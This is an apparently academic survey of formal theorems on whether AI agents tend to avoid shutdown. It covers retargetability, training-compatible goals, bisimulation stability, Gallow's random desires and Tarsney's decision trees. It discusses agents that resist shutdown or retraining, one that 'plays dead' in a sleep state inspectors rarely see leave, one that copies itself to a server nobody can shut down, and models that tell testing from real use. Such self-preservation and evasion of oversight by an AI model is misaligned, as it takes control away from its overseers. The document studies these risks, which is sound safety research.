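| 10, 5, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.993 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 10, 0, 5 | 1 | 0 | 0.993 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 5, 10, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.007 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 5, 0, 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.007 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 0, 10, 5 | 0 | 1 | 0.000 | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 0, 5, 10 | 0 | 1 | 0.000 | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Average | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |

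The maximiser, the minimiser and the Boltzmann chooser each favour fruit in four of the six orders and the ghost in the other two. According to a caption in the paper, the satisficer also favours fruit in two-thirds of the orders, but the paper's figures show it favouring fruit in two and tying in the other four. The theorem still holds because the satisficer never favours the ghost. The random chooser favours fruit in all six orders. It counts as retargetable only because it never favours the ghost and so never needs retargeting.

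Every procedure except the stubborn one picks the off state at the same average rate. Turner and Tadepalli's general theorem (Theorem A.13) covers any procedure whose choice depends only on the expected utilities of its options. If we swap two outcomes along with their utilities, such a procedure makes the matching choice, because it treats no outcome specially. Over a whole orbit, it therefore picks each ending equally often. With three outcomes behind a hub and one off state, such a procedure choosing among the four endings picks the off state a quarter of the time on average, whether it optimises well, badly or not at all.

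Better optimisation therefore makes the choice depend more on what the agent values in this model, but doesn't lower the average chance of shutdown. The maximiser is always shut down under two of the six orders and never under the others, while the random chooser has the same chance of shutdown under all six.

The theorem also covers a *quantiliser*, which picks at random from some top fraction of its options, and an agent that samples a few options at random and takes the best. Suppose the second agent makes two independent draws from the four endings in the hub example. Even if it values the off state most, it has only a 7/16 chance of drawing that state at least once, so it stays on more often than not.

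The stubborn procedure fails the test because it responds to the ghost itself, whatever the utilities are. An agent built to switch off on request, regardless of its other goals, would fail in the same way. Its safety would depend on whether it recognised such a request in a new setting, and adding outcomes behind the hub would not change its choice.

Outside the class that Theorem A.13 covers, the condition must be checked case by case. Turner and Tadepalli describe a procedure with a setting from 1 to 6, under which Pac-Man dies only when the setting is 1. This procedure is retargetable towards survival, because swapping 1 with any other number saves Pac-Man. A procedure under which Pac-Man survived only when the setting was 1 would be retargetable towards death. For rules like these, checking the condition takes about as much work as counting the settings directly.

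### Learning to leave the first room

Checking is harder when the procedure is a learning algorithm, because nobody can write down what it will do for every reward function. Turner and Tadepalli begin with a *bandit* learner, which learns how much reward each action gives by trying actions repeatedly. It has five actions and 100 trials. On most trials it repeats the action that looks best so far, but with probability ε it tries one of the others. The rewards are fixed, so the learner ends up with the best action if it has tried that action at least once.

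The learner's chance of never trying the best action is at most (1 − ε/4)¹⁰⁰. This is about 8% at ε = 0.1, so swapping the rewards of two actions will usually swap what the learner does. Turner and Tadepalli conclude that the learner is four-fold retargetable from any one action to the other four. Their proof assumes enough exploration to make the chance of missing the best action close to zero. At ε = 0.01 the bound is 78%, and the argument no longer shows that the learner will find the best action.

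The paper's next example is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player avoids traps and collects keys, swords, torches and amulets. Rewards are so rare that learning algorithms were known to struggle with the game. Suppose a programmer assigns a weight to each kind of item and rewards the agent after 1,000 steps according to what it is holding. An agent that stays in the first room can finish with a key or with nothing. One that explores the whole level can also finish with only a sword, only a torch or only an amulet. The key's weight can be swapped with each of the other three. As a result, within each orbit (the set of all rearrangements of given weights), at least three settings lead an agent that reliably finds the best inventory to leave the room for every one that keeps it there.

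A learning algorithm has to discover those inventories first. DQN, an influential 2015 algorithm, scored zero in published tests on this game, and Turner and Tadepalli infer that it never picked up the first key. Under their reward scheme, it would therefore never hold an item and would receive no reward under any setting of the reward weights. Rearranging the weights could not change what it learned, so DQN can't be retargeted to leave the first room.

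An agent that can explore three more rooms can find a sword. Turner and Tadepalli assume that the item weights are positive and all different, and argue that the agent will stay in its current room only if the key is worth more than the sword. Swapping those two weights would then make it leave. The argument is loose, because their list of reachable inventories also includes a sword and a key together. With positive weights, that pair is always worth more than a key alone, so an agent that found both would leave whichever item had the larger weight, and the swap would change the behavior only of agents that don't find the pair.

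The assumption of positive weights matters too, as it did in StarCraft. If every weight is negative, the agent does best by finishing with nothing, which it can do without leaving.

Turner and Tadepalli expect Go-Explore, a 2021 algorithm that records how to return to places it has found, to be more retargetable than DQN. They ran neither algorithm on these rewards, and they call part of their analysis semi-formal. Their broader claim, that more impressive algorithms tend to be more retargetable, is a conjecture based on a few cases. It is plausible because people value learning algorithms that they can apply to many different tasks.

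### Competence as part of the situation

An environment's transitions therefore don't determine on their own whether a learner will have the tendency. If an engineer puts two of the hub's three outcomes behind locks that the agent cannot learn to open, the transitions still allow all three outcomes, but the agent can reach only one. The share of reward functions that favour staying on then falls from 3/4 to 1/2. For a more capable agent that learns to open the locks, the share returns to 3/4, even though the environment and the rewards are unchanged.

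A simple calculation shows how gradual the effect can be. Suppose an agent always knows how to switch off, and learns the route to each outcome with the same independent probability d. It then picks the best of the endings it knows. With k outcomes and independent rewards, it switches off with probability

(1 − (1 − d)ᵏ⁺¹)/((k + 1)d)

| Chance of learning each route (d) | 3 outcomes | 9 outcomes | 99 outcomes |
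|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 25% | 10% | 1% |
| 50% | 47% | 20% | 2% |
| 10% | 86% | 65% | 10% |

The agent moves down the table if the routes are harder to find and up if it explores better. Adding outcomes can make up for poor exploration, because an agent that finds one route in ten will still find about ten out of 99. For one agent with fixed values, learning another route has the same effect as adding an outcome, so it never makes staying on less attractive.

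The calculation assumes that switching off is easy. In Montezuma's Revenge, an incompetent agent stays where it started, and incompetent agents in other settings also tend to get the default outcome. If operators can switch an agent off unless it takes some complicated countermeasure, an agent that can't learn the countermeasure will be switched off regardless of what it values. If an agent runs until it finds a hidden switch, one that can't find the switch will stay on, even if it would prefer to be off.

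According to Turner and Tadepalli, training agents was not yet dangerous in 2022 because the agents were not competent enough. They argued that optimal policies already had an incentive to avoid shutdown, but that the reinforcement learning agents of the time could not learn the long sequences of actions needed to do so. If they are right, an agent's record of accepting shutdown may be weak evidence of how a more capable successor trained on the same rewards would behave.

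They also conjecture that, under mild conditions, a procedure that approaches one with the tendency as it runs longer will show the tendency itself after some finite time. Those conditions would have to deal with ties, because an algorithm that has nearly finished learning could break several ties in the same direction, as the 99-to-1 odds did in the earlier example.

### When only one action is safe

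Suppose an agent at the start of Montezuma's Revenge has five actions, and all of them are fatal except climbing down the ladder. A bandit learner rewarded for the action itself will choose a fatal action under at least 4/5 of the settings in an orbit (counting ties). A planner rewarded for where it ends up will tend to climb down, because climbing down can lead to many more final situations than dying can.

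The same counting theorem applies to the bandit and the planner but leads to opposite conclusions about survival, because the bandit is retargetable over actions and the planner over outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli consider retargetability over actions less worrying but also less useful in practice, since people usually want an agent to bring about a result and don't mind which actions it takes.

Changes to the environment affect the two kinds of agent differently. Suppose a machine has five buttons. One leads to a hub with nine outcomes, and the other four switch the machine off, all into the same off state. With independent rewards for each button, the machine stays on with probability 1/5. With independent rewards for each final state, a far-sighted planner stays on with probability 9/10. Adding five more off buttons lowers the first probability to 1/10 but leaves the second at 9/10. Adding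 outcomes behind the hub raises the second probability and does not change the first.

This distinction also matters for random behaviour. The random chooser in the Pac-Man table picks an ending at random and then acts competently to reach it. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to driving to a random destination rather than turning the steering wheel at random. An agent that picked one of five actions at random at every step, one of them always fatal, would have only an 11% chance of surviving ten steps.

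### Do trained networks fit the description?

In this framework, retargetability is a property of the training process, and power-seeking is a property of the policy it produces. A programmer chooses the reward function before training, and rearranging it afterwards doesn't change the network without more training. Counting over an orbit therefore means counting the networks that different reward functions would have produced. Thorstad expects many of his objections to the original theorems to apply to extensions like this one, and his objection about motivational inertness clearly does. A developer who can easily retarget a system can also choose one of the minority of settings that don't lead to power-seeking.

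Turner and Tadepalli extend their argument from the training process to the motives of an advanced agent, a step they call speculation. A highly capable trained agent may use its own model of the world to pursue goals that it represents internally. Different reward functions would presumably instil different internal goals, much as changing a person's reward circuitry would change that person's priorities. If so, most reward functions would train agents that seek power.

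Turner himself had raised a difficulty for this step in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, and the paper discusses it in a footnote. During training, reward adjusts the network, reinforcing some patterns of behaviour over others. This doesn't ensure that the trained network has reward as its goal, or that it will keep maximising reward in situations unlike those it trained in. Thorstad cites an agent that trained on opening chests with keys and learned to treat collecting keys as a goal too. Where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests.

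This objection is severe for the original theorems about optimal policies. A theorem about the best policy for a chest-opening reward doesn't apply to an agent that wants keys. Retargetability requires only that rearranging the rewards in training would rearrange the resulting behaviour in the right way. An agent could meet this condition without wanting reward, but someone would have to show that it does. The key collector illustrates how the link between reward and behaviour can weaken outside the training environment. Turner later wrote that the 2021 paper "super strongly" makes the mistake of treating reward as the agent's target. He thought the retargetability paper makes it to a lesser degree, partly because it deals with learned policies.

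Turner and Ngo debated a related point. Turner argued that an agent needn't be optimal to avoid shutdown. People can see that most reward functions offer something better than being off, so a more intelligent agent should see it too. Ngo replied that convergent goals matter when an agent is in use, and that they depend on what it learned to want. Perhaps neural networks learn to follow rules easily but learn long-range planning with difficulty, in which case training on almost any reward function might produce agents that do well without acquiring a drive to survive. A network that had learned a firm rule to accept shutdown would resemble the stubborn procedure, and retraining it on a rearranged reward might change its other behaviour but leave the rule intact.

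Turner conceded Ngo's point about optimal policies and wrote that ignoring it had made his work much less useful. In his revised view, the theorems concern "internal utility functions over an internal planning ontology". An ontology here is the set of concepts the agent uses to plan. A delivery robot might plan in terms of parcels, doors and people, even if its designers defined the reward over map coordinates.

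This reading makes the theorems more relevant to capable agents but much harder to apply. A programmer can rearrange a reward function and train again, but nobody can yet list all the concepts a large network plans with, let alone rearrange its goals among them. The retargetability condition becomes a hypothesis that the network contains a planner that would pursue a different goal just as readily if only the goal changed. If so, Theorem A.13 applies to the planner, and the outcomes to count are those the planner can represent and knows how to reach. We would still need to know which goals training tends to produce. Because training fixes the network's weights before it enters an unfamiliar situation, we would also need a way to reason about what a single trained network does there. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) addresses this problem by applying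 retargetability to new situations.

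## What can be predicted when a trained agent meets a new situation?

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar consider which goals could explain an agent's behaviour at the end of training. They divide the states of an MDP into those the agent visited during training and those it didn't. The *training-compatible goal set* contains every reward function for which the trained agent's actions are optimal in all the visited states.

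Their example is CoinRun, a video game in which training rewards an agent for reaching a coin. The coin is always at the end of the level during training, so the same moves achieve both the goal of reaching the coin and the goal of reaching the end, and both goals are in the set. When researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

The set of reward functions compatible with training can include many different functions. Doubling every reward keeps a function in the set, and a function that gives 0 everywhere is also in it, because it makes every action optimal. Krakovna and Kramar conclude that a function also stays compatible if the rewards of unvisited states are rearranged, because the agent never collected those rewards and the change doesn't affect what it earned in training.

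### A choice in an unfamiliar state

Their theorem concerns an agent in an unvisited state where one action is certain to switch it off. It rests on these assumptions:

- The agent has learned a goal that a reward function can represent, and it acts optimally for that goal.
- Training picks the goal at random from the compatible set, with no goal more likely than another.
- The numbers of states and actions are finite, and no reward is negative.
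- The off state is unvisited, and the agent cannot get from the new state back to any state it visited in training.
- The agent is far-sighted enough, in a sense that depends on how long it takes to reach the alternatives to shutdown.

The agent also collects the off state's reward only once, on arrival. In the earlier examples it collected that reward at every later step.

The proof applies Turner and Tadepalli's counting theorem inside the compatible set. Let V be the discounted number of times the agent can visit a *recurrent* state, one it can keep returning to. If switching off is optimal, the off state's reward is at least V times the recurrent state's reward, so it is the higher reward whenever V is above 1. If the two rewards are swapped, the agent can collect the higher reward V times by staying on, but would get the lower reward only once by switching off, so it stays on. If there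 are n such recurrent states, each goal that favours switching off has n swapped versions that favour staying on, so in each orbit at least n compatible goals favour staying on for every one that favours switching off. This ratio leaves out goals that make the two options equally good.

The condition on V determines how far-sighted the agent must be. If the agent can enter a room on the next step and stay there, V is 1/(1 − γ), which is above 1 for any positive γ. If it must first cross ten corridor states, γ must exceed about 0.84, or about 0.97 with 100 corridor states. More rooms therefore count towards n as γ rises.

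### A robot in a new building

Suppose a robot starts each training run in a lobby. It can go to a parcel shelf or an empty corner, and it stays wherever it goes. Training rewards it for being at the shelf, and it learns to go there. Someone then carries the robot to the entrance of a new building, where it can switch off or settle in any of three rooms. The example has eight states, three old and five new.

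In this example, γ = 0.9 and the orbit contains the 56 ways to give one state a reward of 10, another 6 and the rest 0. Training rules out the 13 in which the corner has a higher reward than the shelf. The last two rows of the table each add one feature to the training environment.

| Goals counted | Favour staying on | Favour switching off | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 56 arrangements | 36 | 8 | 12 |
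| The 43 compatible with training | 30 | 6 | 7 |
| Compatible, if the lobby also had an off switch that the robot left alone | 24 | 2 | 7 |
| Compatible, if the lobby also had doors to the three rooms that the robot left alone | 3 | 6 | 7 |

The second row satisfies the theorem, which guarantees a ratio of at least three to one. If the robot collected the off state's reward at every step, the first two rows would be 33 to 11 and 27 to 9, so the ratio would be exactly three to one both before and after training. Similarly, if rewards are independent, switching off is optimal with probability 1/4 under the same every-step convention, whether or not we condition on the robot's choice of the shelf. In this model, knowing about the robot's training doesn't help us predict what it will do in the new building. We predict that it will avoid shutdown, but we would predict the same for an untrained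 agent with random goals.

Giving the off reward only once accounts for much more of the robot's avoidance of shutdown than the number of rooms does. With γ = 0.99 and rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, a robot with one available room switches off with probability 1/200, and a robot with three rooms does so with probability of about 1 in 4 million. For a far-sighted agent that collects the off reward repeatedly, the probabilities are 1/2 and 1/4.

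The ban on negative rewards matters for the same reason. If every new state has a reward of −1, the robot receives −1 once if it switches off and −1 at every step if it stays on. It therefore switches off, and swapping the rewards doesn't change this because they are all equal. This is also why Martin, Everitt and Hutter's agents sought death when all their rewards were negative.

### Which new situations does the theorem cover?

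The theorem covers the move to the new building because everything the robot can reach from the entrance is new to it. Krakovna and Kramar rule out routes from the new situation back to the training states, but the proof still works with such routes if we count only the unvisited rooms. If the robot could return from the entrance to the shelf, staying on would be better under 37 compatible goals, and switching off would be better under four.

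The result can fail if there are routes from the training states to the new ones. The last row of the table meets every assumption on the list, yet switching off wins by six to three. The robot left the doors alone in training, which shows that it values no room more than the shelf, but its behaviour puts no limit on how much it values being off. Swapping the off state's reward with a room's could therefore make a door the best choice in the lobby, and the new reward function would then be incompatible with training. To rule this out, it is enough to require that no action the robot declined in training leads to any of the new states.

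If the robot had an off switch in training and didn't use it, the effect is the opposite. The robot has shown that it prefers the shelf to being off, which rules out four of the six goals that favoured shutdown. So what an agent declined to do in training can help predict what it will do in states it never visited, and can make shutdown seem either more or less likely.

We can't use the theorem to predict what the agent will do in situations that consist only of states it has already visited. If the transitions are also the same as before, the agent's old action is optimal under every compatible goal, so we can expect the agent to repeat it unless other actions are equally good. If an engineer changes the transitions, for example by locking away the shelf and installing an off switch, we may no longer be able to predict the agent's action from its old behaviour. We know that the robot ranked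 the shelf at least as high as the corner, but not whether it prefers the corner to being off.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, counts this theorem among several that make substantial assumptions about both the agent's goals and the decisions it faces. He points out that such results give only limited support to Bostrom's claim, which covers a wide range of goals and situations.

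### Does training leave new states completely open?

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, rejects the assumption that training is equally likely to produce any goal compatible with it. A person who comes across an unattended pet albino snake will probably leave it alone, even if they have never seen one, because they have learned that stealing is wrong. If their goals for new states were drawn at random, the chance of leaving it alone would be at most one half, and would fall as we considered more things they could do with the snake. Thorstad argues that current AI systems also learn general features such as theft and danger, and respond to those features in unfamiliar cases. He also notes that the assumption needs further work when there are infinitely many reward functions.

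This objection is serious because a robot with a camera hardly ever receives the same image twice. If each image is a state, almost every moment after training is a new situation. Training would then constrain the robot's goals no more after a shadow moves than after the robot moves to another building. But trained systems succeed on new inputs, which shows that training constrains them far more than this.

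CoinRun is also evidence against treating rewards in a new situation as a random draw. Suppose a level with a relocated coin has 100 places where the agent could stop. If the rewards there were unrelated to training, the end of the level would be the best place about one time in a hundred. The agent ran to the end, presumably because it had learned to value something that the new level shared with the old ones.

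But the wrong feature carried over, which shows that an agent can generalise reliably and still not do what its designers wanted. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad replies that the range of such errors narrows as systems become more capable and train in more varied environments, and that many known examples involve very simple systems. Variety helps when it separates the features that matter. Moving the coin around during training would separate it from the end of the level, but adding a thousand levels with the coin at the end would not.

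How a trained agent responds to a shutdown request in a new situation depends on which features occurred together in training. Suppose a robot always switched off when an operator asked, and the operator always asked at the loading bay. The rules "switch off when asked" and "switch off at the loading bay" fit its training equally well, but they give different results when someone asks in a corridor. Thorstad accepts that training may offer too little experience of shutdown requests, but he points out that this doesn't follow from the theorem and would need a separate argument.

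In a simple mixture model, the number of rooms makes a large difference only if training has probably taught the robot nothing relevant. Let q be the probability that the robot has learned to switch off in cases like the new one. Otherwise, treat its rewards there as independent, with the off state's reward collected at every step. With n rooms, a far-sighted robot switches off with probability q + (1 − q)/(n + 1). If q is 0.9, this probability is 0.925 with three rooms and 0.901 with 99. If q is 0.1, it drops from 0.325 with three rooms to 0.109 with 99.

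### Measuring the distance between two environments

Another way to predict behaviour is to start with an agent that shuts down and see how much its environment can change before it no longer does. Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024) study this for two kinds of agent in *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents*. They designate a set of states as *safe*, which the agent cannot leave once it enters. Shutdown is the standard example.

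They first need a measure of how much an environment has changed. A *bisimulation metric* replaces exact bisimulation, the yes-or-no test for merging states, with a distance, which is 0 for states that pass the test. The distance between two states is

d(s, t) = max over actions of [c_R × difference in reward + c_T × W(next states)]

The weights c_R and c_T add up to 1, and c_T is at least γ. W measures how far probability must move to turn one action's distribution over next states into the other's. To calculate it, multiply each amount of probability moved by the distance between the two states it moves between, add up the results, and take the smallest total possible. The definition is recursive because the distance between two states depends on the distances between their possible next states, but it has a unique solution when applied to two environments.

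To compare two environments, we match each state to the closest state in the other environment. The distance between the environments is the largest distance between any state and its match. We don't have to decide in advance which states correspond, and the environments can have different numbers of states.

In a small example with γ = 0.9 and weights of 0.1 and 0.9, a machine starts with a job to do. Any first action completes the job, earns a reward of 1 and moves the machine to a state called "done". There it can wait, for a reward of −1 per step, or press a red or a blue button. Either button switches it off permanently, and all later rewards are 0. The best policy is to do the job and then press a button, which takes two steps.

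The done state and the off state are far apart because waiting carries a penalty of 1 in the done state and none in the off state, and this difference repeats at every step the machine waits. The distance d between them therefore satisfies d = 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × d, which gives d = 1.

### When does shutdown carry over?

Gunter and colleagues call an environment (N, ε)-safe if every policy whose value is within ε of optimal in every state reaches a safe state in at most N steps on average, wherever it starts. The machine's environment is (3, 0.5)-safe. A policy whose value is within 0.5 of optimal waits in the done state with a probability of at most about 0.34 per step, so it switches off within about 2.5 steps on average.

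By their stability theorem (Theorem 5.7), for any (N, ε)-safe environment there is some positive δ such that a second environment is (N + 1, ε/2)-safe if it is less than δ from the first and each of its safe states is more than √δ from every state that isn't safe. Near-optimal agents in the second environment still shut down, at most one step later on average.

Suppose each of the machine's buttons now fails 1% of the time, leaving it in the done state with no penalty. The distance between the old and new environments is 0.9 × 0.01 × 1 = 0.009. The best policy now takes 2.01 steps on average instead of 2, and direct calculation shows that the new environment is (4, 0.25)-safe, which matches the theorem's conclusion.

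The guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because an agent can resist shutdown for a while and still count as "safe" if it switches off later. Gunter and colleagues also point out that giving every step a 1/N chance of shutdown makes any environment safe within N steps on average. If N is one million, this is a tiny change that hardly anyone would accept as a safety measure.

The permitted δ may also be extremely small, and calculating the distance takes a lot of computation. If both environments have n states, the worst-case running time grows slightly faster than n⁵, so doubling n makes the worst case more than 32 times longer.

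### A machine that plays dead

The requirement that safe states stand apart from all others is essential. Gunter and colleagues show this with a "playing dead" state, which is almost indistinguishable from shutdown, but which the agent can eventually leave. They compare it to behaviour that researchers have seen in digital organisms in evolution experiments.

In the formal construction, every route to the off state leads to the playing-dead state instead, so no policy can switch the agent off. The example shows that the condition is needed, but it doesn't show an agent preferring to play dead. A small change to the machine gives the agent a choice between switching off and playing dead.

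Leave the red button as it was, but let the blue button put the machine to sleep. Sleeping earns and costs nothing. While the machine waits asleep, it has a 0.1% chance at each step of waking up to a new job. It can also press red while asleep and switch off permanently. The distance x between sleep and off satisfies

x = 0.9 × (0.999x + 0.001 × 1)

so x is about 0.0089, and this is also the distance between the old and new environments. By this measure, the new blue button is about as small a change as the buttons that fail 1% of the time.

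| Change to the machine | Distance from the original | What the best policy does |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | switches off after 2 steps |
| Buttons fail 1% of the time | 0.0090 | switches off after 2.01 steps on average |
| Blue button leads to sleep | 0.0089 | never switches off permanently |

The best policy now presses blue, sleeps for 1,000 steps on average, does the next job and presses blue again. An inspector who watched the sleeping machine for 100 steps would have less than a 10% chance of seeing it wake. Reducing the per-step chance of waking to one in a million shrinks the distance to about 0.000009, and the best policy still never presses red. Sleep becomes equivalent to being off only when the chance of waking is exactly zero.

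In the done state, pressing blue is worth only about 0.008 more than pressing red. The buttons were equally good in the original environment, so even this small advantage is enough to make blue the better choice. A policy that kept pressing red would be very close to optimal, but the optimal policy does not switch off, and the definition of safety requires every near-optimal policy to do so.

Many real machines have a standby mode. The theorem applies to them only if the designers can either count standby as safe, which requires that the machine be unable to leave it, or show that standby is far enough from the off state.

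### Policies that respond smoothly

The second kind of agent has a fixed policy and needs no reward function. Gunter and colleagues intend this case to include language models, which produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A state consists of the model's *embedding* of its input (a list of numbers from one of its internal layers) and facts about the world that the model doesn't receive. The actions are tokens, and the policy is the model itself. Gunter and colleagues assume that the token probabilities change smoothly with the embedding, at a rate no greater than a known limit b.

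Safety is now the probability of ever reaching a safe state. The size of a change to the environment is

½ × (number of states) × b × (total movement of the embeddings) + (total change in transition probabilities)

A slightly reworded request would move the embeddings a little. The theorem (Theorem 6.5) shows that safety can jump upwards after a tiny change but can fall only gradually. For small enough changes, with a single safe state, the fall is less than the size of the change multiplied by

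1/(1 − λ) × (1 + 1/(1 − λ))

Here λ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of transitions among the states from which the agent can still reach safety. If the agent has the same chance of staying in those states at every step, λ is that chance.

Suppose an agent switches off with probability 0.1 at each step and otherwise carries on, so it is certain to switch off eventually. A change then gives it a 0.001 chance at each step of copying itself to a server that nobody can shut down, and reduces its chance of carrying on by the same amount. The total change in transition probabilities is 0.002 and λ is 0.9, so the formula limits the fall in safety to 22 percentage points, while the actual fall is about one point.

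If the agent switches off with probability 0.01 per step instead, the same change lowers safety by about nine points, because the agent runs longer and has more chances to escape. The bound rises to more than 2,000 points, which is too large to be informative. The theorem's guarantee is therefore weakest for agents that run for a long time before stopping.

When there are many states, even tiny movements in the embeddings can also add up to a large change. If there are 1,000 states, b is 1 and each embedding moves by only 0.001, the size of the change is 500. Gunter and colleagues acknowledge that the permitted changes may be too small to be useful. They add that the problem gets worse as models become more capable, because they can better distinguish testing from real use and so their embeddings of the two will be further apart, though developers can at least measure the distance between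 those embeddings.

Playing dead is not a small change under this measure. Redirecting the blue button from off to sleep moves all of its probability to a different destination, which adds 2 to the size of the change, however small the chance of waking. Under the bisimulation metric, the two destinations are nearly the same because their rewards and prospects are nearly the same. So whether a change counts as small depends on the kind of agent one wants to predict.

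### Can both predictions be right?

Suppose a robot learned in one building to switch off after each delivery, and someone moves it to a second building with an identical layout. Every camera image is different, so every state is new. If its goal is a random one from the set compatible with its training, the robot will probably avoid shutdown, and more rooms make this more likely. If its goal depends on deliveries in the same way in both buildings, the bisimulation distance is 0 and the robot will switch off as before.

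The theorems don't contradict each other, because they make different assumptions about what the new states are worth to the agent. Krakovna and Kramar assume that those values are unrelated to training. To apply the stability theorem for near-optimal policies, we have to know the values, since we can't calculate the distance without the rewards in both environments. Those rewards must also come from the reward function the agent actually learned. In CoinRun, a calculation based on the coin would apply to agents that pursue the coin, but the trained agent pursued the end of the level. Gunter and colleagues say that their model doesn't avoid this problem. Their result for fixed policies does, but it requires measurements of the policy and its environment precise enough to give a useful bound.

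One could combine the two approaches by taking candidate goals from the training-compatible set and using the distance to identify which of them would keep the agent switching off in the new environment. If we were 80% confident that the robot had learned a goal that passed this test, we could be at least 80% confident that it would still switch off, provided it acted close to optimally. This would require a manageable list of candidate goals with a probability for each, which neither paper provides.

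When the rewards are known, the metric can also show when an incentive to avoid shutdown will survive a change to the environment. The optimal values of two matched states, and the values of each action in them, differ by at most a constant times the distance between the states. With γ = 0.9 and the weights used above, the constant is 10. If an agent can enter a room on the next step and receive a reward of 1 per step there from then on, while being off gives no reward, staying on is worth 9 more than switching off. A change that puts the agent's state at a distance d from the original can shift each action's value by at most 10d, and so reduce this advantage by at most 20d. The agent will therefore still avoid shutdown after any change with d below 0.45. The machine's preference for sleep over shutdown was worth only 0.008, so a penalty of 0.01 for pressing the blue button would have reversed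 it.

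## Do other formal models agree on when power is worth seeking?

The theorems discussed so far concern agents that collect rewards from the states of an MDP. Other researchers have studied the same question with models of resources, whole plans, a human overseer, and cause and effect. If the same changes to the environment matter in all of these models, the conclusions depend less on the choice of an MDP. The models agree only in part. In several, agents favour actions that lead to more choices later, but costs, risks and other people's knowledge can outweigh the number of outcomes.

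### Taking resources from places the agent ignores

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares built an early model of this kind in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2015). As Tarsney describes it, the environment is divided into regions, and the agent allocates resources among them at each step. Rules determine how each region changes and what new resources the allocation yields. The model concerns the incentive to take resources from a region the agent doesn't care about and spend them in one it does.

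In a small example with this structure, an agent cares only about its factory, which turns each unit of resources into one unit of value. The agent has 10 units and can harvest a nearby forest for 6 more, but harvesting uses up 2. It harvests because that yields 14 units of value instead of 10. If harvesting used up 6 or more units, the agent would have no incentive to do it.

The agent has no reason to harvest wood if the cost rises to 6, if the factory can't use more than 10 units, or if the wood would arrive too late. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* gives an example of the last case. An agent that only wants to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would delay the delivery by stopping to gather resources.

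The agent's indifference to the forest also matters. An indifferent agent is certain to harvest the trees, but one that values the intact forest at more than 4 leaves them standing. If that value is equally likely to be anything from −20 to 20, the agent harvests with probability 0.6.

### Drawing desires at random

Gallow gives each way the world might turn out, as far as the agent knows, a number for how well it would satisfy the agent's desires. He doesn't assume indifference, but draws these numbers at random under three conditions: they all have the same average, each is spread symmetrically around that average, and learning some of them reveals nothing about the others. The agent chooses the action with the highest expected satisfaction.

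In a one-off choice between two actions with different expected consequences, each action is equally likely to be the better one (Proposition 3). This is because reflecting the value the agent gives each world about the average, so that a world 5 points above it moves to 5 points below, reverses the agent's preference, and the reflected desires are just as probable as the originals.

It follows that no action can be best with a probability above 1/2, however many alternatives there are, because it would have to beat each of them. Gallow also proves that when n actions lead to entirely separate sets of worlds, each is best with a probability of at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ (Proposition 5). With three such actions, the probability for each therefore lies between 25% and 50%, which is why Gallow speaks of biases and not of predictions.

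One bias favours actions that leave less to chance. If the values of all outcomes follow the same bell curve, an action with a certain outcome is more likely to be best than a gamble is (Proposition 4). A gamble's value is an average over several outcomes, and averages are extreme less often than single values. For example, suppose an agent can choose a certain outcome or one of two coin tosses, and no outcome appears in more than one option. The certain outcome is best with probability 37%, and each coin toss is best with probability 32%. The certain outcome is also the most likely of the three options to be worst.

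Another bias favours actions that allow more choices later. Gallow explains it differently for two kinds of agent. A *resolute* agent picks the best complete plan at the start and sticks to it. A *sophisticated* agent predicts what it will want to do at each later stage and chooses its next step accordingly.

In the hub example with three outcomes, a resolute agent can plan to switch off or to go on to any one of the outcomes. Each of these four plans is best with probability 1/4, so the agent has no bias between any two of them. But three of the four begin by going on, so the agent goes on with probability 3/4. A sophisticated agent compares being off with the best of the three outcomes, so it also goes on with probability 3/4. Gallow warns that the two kinds of agent need not be equally biased in other cases.

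Gallow's assumptions also exclude the earlier reversal, in which switching off was best more often than going to a hub that offered only gambles. That result relied on lopsided rewards, and Gallow's are symmetric. In his model, if there is only one way to be off, switching off is a single plan and can't be best more than half the time.

### When more choices mean more danger

The two biases can favour different actions in the same decision. In Gallow's example, an agent can end the game safely or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If it plays and survives, it faces the same choice again. Ending the game leaves less to chance, but playing leads to more choices.

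The table gives the chance that the certain option is best when desires follow a bell curve. The certain option is switching off in the first two rows and the safe option in the last two.

| Alternative to the certain option | Chance that the certain option is best |
|---|---|
| Choose among three certain outcomes | 25% |
| Choose between two gambles, each spread evenly over 25 outcomes | 46% |
| Play Russian roulette once | 50% |
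| Play once and, after surviving, choose whether to play again | 36% |

The chance of a second game makes the agent more likely to risk its life in the first. So a bias towards more choices is not the same as a bias towards survival. The two coincide in the hub because the agent must stay on to reach any of the later choices, and no route to them is dangerous.

Gallow also finds a bias towards keeping one's present desires. Suppose a robot can either keep its desires and then choose between two outcomes, or let engineers give it new desires that will make it choose the first. If it may also care whether its desires change, changing them leads to one outcome and keeping them leads to the better of two others, so it keeps them with probability 2/3.

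Giving retrained robots access to a hundred new rooms would not reduce this bias. If the robot knows which room its new desires would select, retraining still leads to only one outcome, and the probability stays at 2/3. If it doesn't know, retraining is a gamble, and the probability rises towards 3/4. In Thorstad's Dreamland, by contrast, extra states attract the agent because it would choose among them with its current desires.

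### Which situation offers more power?

Tarsney uses decision trees, in which an agent makes choices, chance events occur with fixed probabilities, and the process ends in one of a finite number of outcomes. Each strategy produces a *lottery*, a list of each outcome's probability. Roughly, an agent has more power if it can choose from a larger set of lotteries.

His random agents maximise the expected value of a randomly drawn utility function. Shuffling a function's utilities among outcomes must not change how likely it is to be drawn, and the draw may not rule out any range of utility functions. Unlike Gallow, he doesn't need the utilities to be symmetric around an average or independent of one another. He excludes agents that value every outcome equally, since they have no real goals.

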